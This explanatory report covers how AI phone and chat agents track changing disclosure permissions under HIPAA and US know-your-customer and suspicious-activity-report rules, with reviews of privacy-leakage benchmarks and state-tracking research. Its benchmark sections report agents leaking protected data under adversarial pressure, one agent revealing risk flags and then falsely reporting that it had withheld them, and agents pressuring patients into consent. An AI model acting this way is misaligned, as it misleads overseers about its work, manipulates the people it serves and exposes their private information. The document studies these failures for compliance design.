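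If Robin had been unavailable, the hospital could have used professional judgment to decide whether telling him was in her best interest, and then disclosed only what was directly relevant to his involvement. It could also have waited. HHS notes in a guide for providers that HIPAA does not require them to share information when the patient is absent.

### Agreement and relevance

At turn 4 Robin agrees in words, which is the clearest of three ways to satisfy § 164.510(b)(2). The hospital can also tell her what it plans to disclose and give her a chance to object, or use professional judgment to reasonably infer from the circumstances that she doesn't object. Relias Media's *HHS guidance emphasizes what can be divulged* repeats an example from the HHS guide in which a doctor's office may discuss a patient's bill with her adult daughter, who is with her at the appointment and has questions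 about the charges. The staff there can see both women. A phone agent can't see how Robin reacts, and the regulation doesn't address whether software can exercise professional judgment, but the agent avoids both problems if it asks her outright.

The permission ends if the patient objects. According to HHS (2008), a nurse may discuss a patient's health with her brother if the nurse tells her first and she doesn't object, but not after she has said she doesn't want her family to know. The patient can agree or object orally, unlike when revoking a signed authorization, and HHS does not require providers to document either response. A hospital that uses an agent will still want a record, so that the agent handling the next call can look up what Robin said in this one.

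Robin's agreement lets the agent discuss the bill with her husband, but § 164.510(b) still limits it to information "directly relevant to such person's involvement" in her care or payment. The minimum necessary standard also applies, because disclosures to relatives aren't among its exceptions. Suppose the bill includes a $40 laboratory charge for a pregnancy test, which hospitals often run before surgery, and her husband asks what the charge is for. Although Robin has agreed to let him go over the bill, "a routine test before the operation" answers his question about the money and reveals less about her. If he disputes the charge and asks which test it was, the more specific answer becomes relevant to payment, and the agent could reasonably check with Robin before giving it. The rule's text doesn't settle how much detail is right here.

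At turn 5 the same people are on the line, but the caller's purpose has changed from asking about payment for the knee operation to asking about a separate medical problem. Robin agreed only to let him discuss the bill, and the neurologist's findings are unrelated to it. HHS gives a similar example, in which a nurse may not tell a patient's friend about a past medical problem unrelated to the patient's current condition.

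The agent also has to be careful how it declines. If it says "I can't discuss her neurology appointment," it confirms that she had one, which he may only have suspected. It can avoid this by saying "I can only go over this bill." A billing agent probably shouldn't have access to the notes at all, so that it can't reveal them by mistake.

Robin can change what the hospital may disclose. If she says she wants her husband to help with her neurological care, more information becomes relevant to his involvement, and the hospital may tell him more. If she asks about the findings herself, the exception for disclosures to the patient applies. Her husband would still hear the reply, so the agent should first ask whether she wants him on the line.

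### When the doctor joins

The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply to what the hospital tells Dr. Shah for Robin's treatment. He may ask for the surgeon's report and Robin's medication list, and for the neurologist's notes if he thinks they bear on what he prescribes. An agent that keeps applying the billing limits would wrongly withhold information from a doctor deciding how to treat her. The billing agent shouldn't have access to most of this information, so it will usually have to transfer the call to someone who does.

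The hospital has to verify Dr. Shah's identity if it doesn't know him, though it didn't have to verify the husband's, because a disclosure for treatment falls under § 164.502 and not under the section on relatives. The exception also depends on the purpose, so if Dr. Shah's office later called to find out which insurer had paid for the operation, the minimum necessary standard would apply again.

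Robin's husband is still listening at turn 6, so the agent can say only what both he and Dr. Shah may hear. The agent can ask the husband to hang up, or ask Robin whether he may stay. When the husband asks one last question about the balance after Dr. Shah has left, the limits from turn 4 apply again. If the same agent handled the whole conversation, the medical notes it fetched for Dr. Shah are still in its context window. Restricting its tools at this point doesn't remove those notes, so only the agent's own restraint, or a guard on its output, will keep them out of the answer.

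### Changes in 2025 and 2026

As of July 2026, neither § 164.502 nor § 164.514 had changed since April 2024, when HHS added provisions on reproductive health care to § 164.502. A federal court in Texas vacated most of those provisions in June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*, but the eCFR still included them in July 2026. A company that copied the eCFR text into an agent's policy would give the agent rules that no longer apply.

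HHS proposed a larger revision of the Privacy Rule in January 2021. The law firm Fenwick reported that HHS expected to issue the final version in August 2026. *Final Rule Implementing Proposed HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes Edges Closer*, published in The HIPAA Journal, still described the revision as pending that month. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the revision may exempt some disclosures involving health plans from the minimum necessary standard when the purpose is care coordination or case management. If Robin's insurer had a nurse arranging her recovery, the hospital might then be able to send that nurse information without first limiting it to the minimum necessary. An agent would need to distinguish care coordination from an ordinary payment enquiry, even when both come from the same insurer.

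Fenwick notes that the proposal would also replace "professional judgment" with "good faith belief" for some disclosures to family and caregivers, including when the patient is incapacitated. The new phrase might suit software better, since it doesn't assume that a professional is making the decision. The change would not affect turn 4, where Robin is on the line and can speak for herself.

Two related rule changes, one still pending, affect the records used in the call. Substance use treatment records have their own federal rules, known as Part 2. Organisations had until February 16, 2026 to comply with a revision that brought those rules closer to HIPAA, according to The HIPAA Journal. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that a planned revision of the Security Rule, which governs how organisations protect electronic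 records, has slipped by more than a year.

### Routine tasks with no attacker

Researchers have tested whether models limit what they disclose, but mostly against a broader idea than HIPAA's. Contextual integrity, a theory associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a disclosure is right or wrong relative to its setting. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) summarizes privacy under this theory as the proper flow of information for a context, as when a patient tells a doctor about an illness. The theory fits the Keller call well, since the same neurology notes may go to Dr. Shah but not to the patient's husband. But it doesn't specify the norms of each setting, so researchers have to supply them. Whether a model follows those norms therefore doesn't determine whether it complies with HIPAA.

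In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of AI agents, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues. The test gave three unnamed models 12 everyday work tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own version and ran every task ten times per model. A fourth model simulated the customer and judged the results, checking separately whether the agent had done the job and whether it had handled sensitive data properly.

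Between 15.0 and 58.3 percent of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Runs met 80 to 100 percent of the individual safety criteria, so a typical failed run broke only one or two of them, though one improper disclosure can be enough to violate a privacy rule.

In one task, which resembles turn 5, a customer was entitled to know when a late laptop would arrive but kept pressing for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the models completed the delivery enquiry correctly every time but also broke a safety criterion every time. The third model was safe every time, though slightly less accurate. Another task, which has the same structure as N(r, q), required the agent to brief two business partners, each of whom could receive details that the other could not.

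The test also shows why an agent's own account is poor evidence of compliance. In one refund case, the agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, revealed them, and then reported that it had withheld them. The researchers caught this by grading the trace.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The strongest model got 58.3 percent of runs fully right on Singapore's six tasks when Singapore tested it, but 35.0 percent when South Korea ran the same tasks in its own environment. The judge's grades matched those of human reviewers on 99.3 percent of criteria in a sample from Singapore and 95.6 percent in one from South Korea, so grading errors probably don't explain most of the gap. The tasks tested data minimisation under company policies and general norms, and none applied HIPAA.

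### Pressure over many turns

A caller may also try to extract information the agent should not disclose. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) presents CMPL, a framework for auditing how agents handle this case. The agent receives a task and a person's profile, with each item labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. A second model, the adversary, converses with the agent to try to extract one protected item. A third model, which is given the true answer, checks after each turn whether the item has leaked.

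In one scenario, the agent answers questions from someone verifying a cardiology claim. It is allowed to disclose the patient's current diagnoses but not her family medical history. In an example from the study, the agent revealed that a relative on her mother's side had died of a heart attack.

Das and colleagues count a leak as explicit when the agent states the protected fact and as implicit when its answers let someone work the fact out. An agent that mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions has effectively disclosed depression without using the word. To capture this, the study defines the adversary's success by its change in belief. Over a conversation of at most T turns, the adversary succeeds at the first turn t at which, for some possible value v of the secret,

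Pr(v | turn t) − Pr(v | turn 0) ≥ α

where α is a threshold set in advance. The idea carries over to the minimum necessary standard. Several statements may each be necessary for a bill and together reveal something that isn't, so a guard that checks one sentence at a time can miss the disclosure.

The adversary obtained protected items in up to 75 percent of conversations, and a 70-billion-parameter adversary was nearly twice as likely to succeed as one with 8 billion. The risk of a leak at each turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then fell. The fall doesn't show that agents become more careful, because each conversation ended once a leak occurred and the longest ones may be those in which the agent was hardest to manipulate from the start.

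CMPL's labels follow a general privacy norm and stay fixed throughout the conversation. Robin's neurology notes could have only one label, even though the right answer is different for her husband at turn 5 and her doctor at turn 6. CMPL therefore measures whether an agent keeps a secret under pressure, but not whether it notices that the purpose has changed.

### Saying less without saying nothing

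The pregnancy test on Robin's bill called for a vaguer answer, and Gomaa and colleagues tested whether models give such answers. In their benchmark, ConVerse, an assistant negotiates for a user with an outside company's agent over travel, a house purchase or insurance. The outside agent is malicious and gives plausible reasons for requesting more personal information than it needs. The 611 privacy attacks target three kinds of data: unrelated to the task, related but private, and useful for the task but only to be shared without the details. In a house search, for instance, the assistant may say that the family needs room for guests, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

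The travel tasks give results for all seven models. Coverage is the share of the required parts of the plan that the assistant completed.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

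Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The two models that leaked least also left more of the plan unfinished than most of the others, so they may have leaked less partly because they did less. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much as GPT-5 and leaked far less often, so an assistant can be useful without leaking as much as GPT-5 did. All seven models have since been superseded.

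Data that the assistant should have shared in a vaguer form leaked most. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed the details in 94.1 percent of attacks on such data, compared with 83.2 percent for related but private data and 57.7 percent for unrelated data. It leaked health information at a rate of 96.2 percent in insurance and 50.0 percent in house buying, though the second figure comes from few cases. The model seems to have treated relevance to the topic as a reason to share everything about it. In a call about Robin's bill, the same habit would lead an assistant to disclose the name of the test.

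The researchers also prompted two models to be cautious and to consider whether each piece of information was necessary for the task, which is close to stating the minimum necessary standard. The attack success rate fell from 67.2 to 43.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6 to 16.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction helped, but attacks still succeeded too often for a hospital to rely on it alone.

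ConVerse comes closer than CMPL to testing for a minimum amount, because it distinguishes levels of detail. But it still tests a general norm rather than HIPAA's standard. Its assistant works for the person whose data is at stake, and HIPAA doesn't bind a patient's own assistant unless the assistant acts for a covered entity or a business associate.

### Health-care work with real procedures

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tests agents on US health-care administration. Its 75 tasks cover requests to insurers to approve treatment, insurers' review of those requests, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their care. The agent works in 20 simulated health-care applications and has a handbook of 1,290 documents. It passes a task only if the result passes a set of fixed checks and an LLM judge approves it.

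The researchers tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, running each combination three times on every task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 18.7 percent on all three. When two of the stronger combinations worked through 25 cases in one session, their average completion rate fell to 3.8 percent. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once, with different patients' cases and conversations mixed in one context. The researchers don't report whether details crossed from one patient to another, but a hospital would have trouble defending that arrangement under a rule that limits access to what each purpose needs.

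χ-Bench uses realistic US procedures, but its pass-or-fail score doesn't isolate how much information the agent disclosed, so a low score isn't evidence of a minimum necessary violation. An agent could fail because it misjudged the medical evidence, which was the most common kind of failure, while disclosing exactly the right amount.

Chen and colleagues did find that the agent obtained what they call illegitimate consent in 337 of the 5,886 failed attempts (5.7 percent). A patient declined to join a care programme, and the agent kept reframing and widening the offer until the patient said yes. That consent was to a programme, not a disclosure, but the same could happen at turn 3 of the Keller call. If Robin had refused to let her husband discuss the bill and the agent had kept asking until she gave in, a check for her agreement alone would still have passed.

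## Opening a bank account under know-your-customer rules

When someone opens a bank account, most new facts add questions that the agent must get answered before the account can open, whereas in the calls to Ruiz's home and about Keller's bill, most new facts changed what the agent could say. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and what risk they pose to the bank. In the United States, these checks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the act.

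### Collecting first, verifying later

Before a bank opens an account for an individual, it must obtain the person's name, date of birth, address and identification number (eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, 31 CFR 1020.220). For a US person, the number is a taxpayer identification number, usually a Social Security number. Someone who isn't a US person can give a passport number instead. Before the account opens, the bank must also tell customers that it is asking for information to verify their identities. It can give this notice orally, so a phone agent can read it aloud.

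The bank has a reasonable time after opening the account to check the customer's information against a document, such as an unexpired driver's license, or against another source, such as a credit bureau's records. The account can open before an item has been checked but not before the bank has it, so an agent needs to store both facts about each item.

If the checks fail, the regulation leaves the next step largely to the bank. The bank's written procedures should describe when to refuse an account, what a customer may do with one while checks continue, when to close it, and when to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN. A model therefore needs the bank's policy as well as the regulation to work out what to do after a failed passport check, and agents at two banks could lawfully respond differently.

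Until 2025, this rule generally required banks to get the taxpayer number from the customer, except for credit card accounts. That June, three federal bank regulators, the OCC, FDIC and NCUA (2025), allowed the banks they supervise to get it from a third party instead. The Federal Reserve followed on July 31, according to Orrick's *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers* (2025). The first three regulators reasoned that card issuers had done this for over 20 years and that FinCEN had found no added money-laundering risk from it. Some commenters doubted that third-party sources were reliable enough.

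The exemption is optional. At a bank that uses it, an application no longer ends when a customer says "I'd rather not give you my Social Security number." The agent can look up the number instead, but the bank must have it before opening the account.

### When the customer is a company

People can hide behind a company, so a second rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, requires the bank to identify them. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines two kinds of beneficial owner: each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company, and a single individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The same person can be both. Whoever opens the account must certify that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

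Indirect ownership has to be calculated. If a woman owns 50 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the customer, her share of the customer is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, and the bank must identify her. If she owns 40 percent of the holding company, her share is 24 percent, and the bank doesn't have to identify her on that basis. An agent that asks "who owns at least a quarter of the company?" may be given the holding company's name. It then has to ask who owns the holding company, and continue until it reaches people.

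Some of a customer's answers make later questions unnecessary. If a trust owns 30 percent of a company, the bank identifies the trustee for that share. An incorporated nonprofit that has filed its organizational documents has to name only the person who runs it. The rule generally doesn't apply to a company with shares listed on a US stock exchange. An agent that works through a fixed list of questions will therefore ask some customers for personal data that the rule doesn't require.

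Until 2026 the bank had to go through this each time a company opened another account, even two on the same day. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of February 13, reduced the duty to three cases:

- the company opens its first account with the bank
- the bank learns facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question
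- the bank's own risk procedures call for a new check

In the third case, the bank can reuse the old information if the customer confirms, aloud or in writing, that it is still accurate. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. An agent could do this with one question and one tool call.

The second case is harder because it depends on what the bank knows. Suppose the finance director of an existing customer asks for a second account and mentions that "the new investors" want it kept separate. She hasn't reported a change of ownership, but the bank now has reason to doubt its records. As with Ruiz's remark about working nights, the agent has to recognize a trigger that the speaker didn't intend as one.

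### The script, step by step

On December 1, 2026, Sam Whitlock opens a chat with a bank's agent. The bank has never dealt with him or his company.

| Step | What happens | What the agent must now obtain | What is on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He gives his name, date of birth and home address | His identification number, from him or, if the bank uses the 2025 exemption, from a third party | Opening an account |
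| 2 | "It's for my company, Whitlock Marine LLC." | The company's name, physical location and taxpayer number; its owners of 25 percent or more; one person who runs it; a certification | Opening the company's account; the personal application |
| 3 | "Irena Dahl owns 40 percent. She's a deputy minister back home." | Her name, address, date of birth and identification number, as for any such owner; anything the bank's own policy adds | Nothing more under the ownership rule; possibly a sign-off under the bank's policy |
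| 4 | He certifies that he owns the other 60 percent, but the operating agreement he uploads gives him 30 and a Paul Reyes 30 | An explanation; Reyes's details, if he is still an owner; a record of how the bank resolved the conflict | Relying on the certification; opening the account |

At step 2 the company becomes the customer, and Whitlock, who is still typing, is now opening the account for it. The agent can reuse the details he gave at step 1 because he turns out to own at least a quarter of the company, but it has to file them under his new role. If he had only been the company's bookkeeper, neither rule would normally have required his date of birth, and the agent should have stopped asking for his number. The bank might still need information about him as a signatory if it couldn't verify the company any other way.

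The agent should next check whether Whitlock Marine already has an account and whether the bank has identified its owners. If both were true, the February order would let the agent skip the ownership questions unless one of the other two cases applied.

An agent is likely to overstate the law at step 3. Banks call someone like Dahl a politically exposed person because a prominent public role carries a risk of corruption. But § 1010.230 has no special requirement for foreign officials, and in August 2020 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators stated that FinCEN's due diligence rule doesn't require extra steps for them as a class. A separate rule, 31 CFR 1010.620, does require enhanced scrutiny of private banking accounts owned by senior foreign political figures. These accounts have a minimum deposit of at least a million dollars and an assigned bank officer. Britain and the EU require enhanced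 checks on foreign office-holders whatever the size of the account.

For an ordinary business account in the US, then, Dahl's position as a minister leads to extra questions only if the bank's risk procedures call for them. The agent may ask where her money comes from, and the bank may insist on an answer. But if the agent tells Whitlock that federal law requires the question because Dahl is a minister, it gives him a false reason. A policy for an agent should mark which questions the law requires and which only the bank requires, so that the agent can answer truthfully when a customer asks why it is asking.

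Questions about immigration require the same care. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* that, after an executive order in May 2026, regulators did not go as far as requiring banks to verify citizenship. On November 17 FinCEN proposed a rule confirming that banks may ask beneficial owners about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors warrant it. The proposal would also make the February order permanent, according to *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed judiciously if FinCEN adopts the rule, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

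The proposal would complicate step 2 because banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The change would not extend to the customer identification rule. If Whitlock had a taxpayer identification number, the bank could accept it at step 1, when he seemed to want a personal account, but not after he mentioned the company.

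### When an answer conflicts with a document

The bank may rely on what a company tells it about its owners only while it knows of nothing that would reasonably call that information into question. Whitlock's operating agreement does call it into question, and the bank arguably knows this as soon as he uploads the file, even if the model hasn't read the page with the ownership table.

There may be an innocent explanation. Reyes may have sold his share in October, and Whitlock may have uploaded an old copy. If the agent asks, "Did Mr. Reyes sell his share?", it supplies Whitlock with an answer. It can let him give his own by asking, "The agreement lists three owners; can you tell me about that?" If he says that Reyes sold, the agent can ask for the document that shows the sale.

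The bank must record how it resolved each substantive discrepancy. A system that keeps only the latest answer in each field erases the evidence the bank needs for that record. The agent should store both versions, with the source and time of each, and leave the field unresolved until someone settles the discrepancy.

If Whitlock had been opening a personal account and his license showed a different birth year from the one he gave, the bank would still have had all four items, and its procedures might have let him use the account in a limited way while it checked. But with the ownership conflict, the bank doesn't yet know whom it has to identify, so it shouldn't open the account.

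Suppose Whitlock replies, "Just leave Paul off, it'll be quicker." That sounds like an attempt to avoid the rule. In its FAQ, reproduced on regalert.today, FinCEN advises a bank that reasonably suspects evasion to consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a suspicious activity report. Each option requires judgment, since Whitlock may only have spoken carelessly, so the agent should stop the application and pass it to compliance staff.

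### The permission that closes silently

The staff review the case, and on December 9 the bank files a suspicious activity report about Whitlock. The next day he returns to the chat and asks why his application is on hold. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), the bank may not tell anyone involved in a reported transaction that it was reported. FinCEN's regulations also bar the bank from disclosing information that would reveal the report's existence.

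When Ruiz's lawyer closed a subject, the agent could tell her why it was stopping. Here the agent can't tell Whitlock why, because the trigger itself is secret. The trigger also comes from outside the conversation, through the input eₜ, so nothing Whitlock has typed since his last visit explains why the agent's permissions changed.

The ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports is narrower than bank staff sometimes assume. On September 2, 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC explained its limits in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. It does not cover the facts on which a report is based. A bank may discuss the transactions, ask about their purpose or the source of the money, and say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud, but only if nothing it says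 reveals that a report exists.

The agent can therefore truthfully tell Whitlock that the ownership details he certified don't match the operating agreement, and that the bank won't open the account until it resolves the mismatch. It doesn't need to invent a system fault or a backlog. If the staff have decided to refuse him, the agent can tell him that too, but it shouldn't say the case is still open.

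The customer then asks, "Have you reported me to the government?" The agent can't say yes, and saying no would be a lie. Saying "I can't discuss that" is safe only if the agent says it to everyone who asks. If it tells customers with no report on file "no, of course not" and refuses to answer only the others, the refusal reveals that a report exists. FinCEN used this reasoning when it issued the current confidentiality rule in 2010, and concluded that banks should also keep confidential the fact that they have not filed a report.

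The requirement can be written as an equation. Let F be 1 if a report exists and 0 if it doesn't, let q be the customer's question, and let x be the facts the agent may discuss. The agent keeps the secret if, for every possible reply,

Pr(reply | q, x, F = 1) = Pr(reply | q, x, F = 0)

Whitlock may still guess that the bank has filed a report, because he knows that he certified something false and that the bank noticed. Under the joint statement, the underlying facts alone don't count as revealing a report, even though a person who knows the reporting rules may be able to deduce from them that one was filed. The test that Das and colleagues used for implicit leaks, which measures how far an adversary's belief moves over a conversation, would be too strict here because it would count a lawful remark about suspected fraud as a leak. The equation excludes only what Whitlock could learn from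 differences in the agent's behavior.

The simplest protection is to keep F out of the agent's context window. A customer-service agent doesn't need to know about the report to explain a mismatch in a document. But an agent that sees no report in the file may sincerely tell the customer that none exists, so it also needs the fixed refusal. The bank also has to check the context for indirect signs of F, such as the note "route all contact to financial crimes". An agent might read such a note out or follow it in a way that customers notice.

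The bank may explain a closure, but the confidentiality rules don't require it to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory, as long as they don't disclose a report. If regulators did so, an agent that now withholds all reasons as a precaution would be breaking a rule.

British and EU law call this "tipping off", but they define it differently. Under section 333A of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is a crime for someone in a regulated business to reveal that a report has been made, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. Article 39 of the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive applies whether or not the disclosure is likely to do so, and it also forbids telling the customer that an analysis for money laundering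 is being or may be carried out. A sentence the US agencies allow, such as "we've restricted your account because of suspicious activity", could therefore be unlawful in Europe, so a bank that works in several countries can't give its agents one script for this.

### Evidence on language models

There is little public evidence on how language models handle KYC or anti-money-laundering conversations. The benchmark LawfulBench includes a task in which a request for erasure conflicts with a duty to retain records. The same conflict could arise if Whitlock opened an account, closed it and asked the bank to delete everything. Under the customer identification rule, the bank must keep his identifying information for five years after closure, so the agent has to refuse that part of the request. It must also do so without mentioning any suspicious activity report that the bank is keeping. A good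 score on retention wouldn't show that a model can keep such a report secret.

In the refund case from the Singapore and South Korea tests, an agent revealed the risk flags it knew it had to withhold. This is the nearest evidence on secrecy, but a single case from outside banking is little basis for estimating how often such disclosures would happen. It does suggest that telling an agent not to mention a report is weak protection if the report is in its context.

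The equation above suggests a more direct test. Researchers could run the same simulated customer against the agent many times, with a report on file in half of the runs, and ask a judge to identify from the transcripts which runs had a report. A judge that does no better than chance has found no leak, though a better judge might. The test would also need to check for false statements, because an agent that always answers "no" would otherwise pass.

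Regulators are nonetheless preparing for wider use. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 includes steps to support AI in banks' anti-money-laundering programs, according to the law firm Pillsbury. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to track and restrict what agents do. Brokers have their own customer identification rule, so a brokerage's agent could face the same conflict as at step 4. If it accepted Whitlock's explanation and opened the account by itself, the firm would have to show who had resolved the discrepancy and why.

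## Experiments on whether language models keep track of changing facts

Almost every message from Sam Whitlock changed what the bank's agent knew about his company, and the agent could apply the ownership rule only if it knew which facts were current. In the model from the first section, the update U turns what people say into the established facts sₜ. Researchers have tested language models on this step alone by giving them a series of updates and asking what is true now. Most of these tests use hotel bookings and objects in boxes, where the right answer is easy to compute.

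### Slots that fill and change

The oldest version of the test is dialogue state tracking. A designer lists the slots, the pieces of information a system needs for its task, such as a day or a phone number. After each turn, a tracker must give the current value of every slot the customer has filled. Many trackers output only the slots that the latest turn filled or changed, and ordinary code merges them into the running record, as in *OrchestraLLM* (2023).

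Suppose Ana Ruiz has no lawyer and arranges for the collector to call her back.

| Turn | She says | Change | Correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Call me Thursday at five about the card." | debt, day and time filled | card, Thursday, 5 p.m. |
| 2 | "Use my mobile." | phone filled | card, Thursday, 5 p.m., mobile |
| 3 | "Actually, make it Friday." | day replaced | card, Friday, 5 p.m., mobile |

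The standard measure, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which the whole predicted state is correct. A tracker that misses the change in the third turn still has three of the four slots right, but the turn counts as wrong, so the tracker scores two out of three, or 67 percent. Averaging over slots instead gives (1 + 1 + ¾) / 3, or 92 percent. *Beyond More Context* (2025) relies mainly on the joint measure because slot averages are often too close to the maximum to distinguish systems. The joint measure also suits a regulated call better, since the collector would phone Ruiz on the wrong day however many other slots were right. Neither measure penalizes a missed withdrawal of consent more than a wrong callback time.

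Early language models did badly on this test. *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (Hudeček and Dušek, 2023) tested five of them on MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. ChatGPT, the best of the five, got the whole state right on 13 percent of turns, or 27 percent when its prompt included examples. The best specialised system reached 60 percent. Giving ChatGPT the correct state raised the share of conversations in which it met the customer's goal from 31 to 47 percent without examples and from 44 to 68 percent with them, compared with 82 percent for the best specialised system.

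### Objects in boxes

In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster devised a test in which a model reads what is in each of seven boxes, then reads up to twelve operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and has to state the contents of each box. If no operation affected a box, the model can copy the answer from the opening description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports results separately by the number of operations that affected the box. It found that models with additional training on computer code tracked the objects better, perhaps because programs are full of variables whose values change.

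Newer models have largely solved the simpler kinds of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts updates into four levels of difficulty and includes sequences of up to 64,000 updates. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Kind of update | In a program | A similar fact in a call | The four models |
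|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, never changed | A date of birth | Strong |
| Overwritten with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | "Make it Friday" | Strong |
| Changed relative to its old value | x = x + 5 | One more call attempt this week | Fall to chance on long inputs |
| Exchanged with another value | swap x and y | "Swap those two appointments" | Fall to chance on long inputs |

Performance fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This is less worrying for regulated calls because most of the triggers in the earlier sections overwrite a value, as when an unknown speaker is identified as a brother, and a call contains perhaps a dozen of them. Counting call attempts is a harder kind of update, but ordinary software can do it.

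Smaller models are less reliable. Two models with seven billion parameters, about the size a company might run on its own machines, got only about 90 percent of the overwriting problems right and did no better than guessing on swaps at any length. They also did worse when the researchers presented the same sequence as edits to spreadsheet cells instead of in a more familiar format. Every update in StateBench is explicit, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can infer from "I work nights" that it shouldn't call at ten in the morning.

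### How a transformer combines updates

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer the representation of a word can draw on the words before it but not the words after it. When Ruiz says "Friday", the representation of the earlier word "Thursday" stays the same, so the model has to work out the current value some other way.

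Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how. They trained small models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had them predict the order after each shuffle. A person would probably keep the current order in mind and change it one shuffle at a time. The trained models instead combined neighbouring shuffles, which works because the grouping doesn't affect the result:

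a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer combines the shuffles in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. For example, "swap the first two objects" and "swap the last two" combine into one larger shuffle, which the model can compute without knowing the objects' starting order. After l layers it has combined 2ˡ shuffles, so n shuffles need about log₂ n layers. Twelve shuffles need four layers, and a hundred need seven.

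The researchers inferred this by replacing some of a model's internal values with values from a different sequence, layer by layer, and seeing which replacements changed the answer. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Some models took a partial shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and these tended to do worse on long sequences. Models generally answered correctly on sequences up to roughly the length they had trained on, then got sharply worse on longer ones. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

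The method needs one more layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so a trained model, which has a fixed number of layers, can only handle sequences up to a certain length. For shuffles of five objects, such a limit probably applies to every method, because a fixed number of layers that handled all lengths would disprove a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Overwriting is easier to track, and in one idealised version of a transformer, a single layer is enough to find the latest value.

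Trained models fail after far fewer updates than their number of layers would allow, because what they learn doesn't carry over reliably to longer sequences. With perfect pairing, 32 layers could cover 2³² updates, or more than four billion.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read models' internal values just before the models answered a plain-English version of the box test. In CodeLlama-13B, the classifiers correctly identified whether an object was in the box the question asked about nearly 90 percent of the time, but located objects across all the boxes less than 30 percent of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only once the question specifies a box. If models handle calls the same way, an agent may never work out who is speaking unless someone asks.

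Tang and colleagues also found that when an object is removed from a box, these models attach a kind of tag to the object that makes them less likely to name it in any box, not only the one it was removed from. The original test didn't reveal this because each object appeared in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote three new kinds of problem and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

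| Problem | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach, and a later one puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

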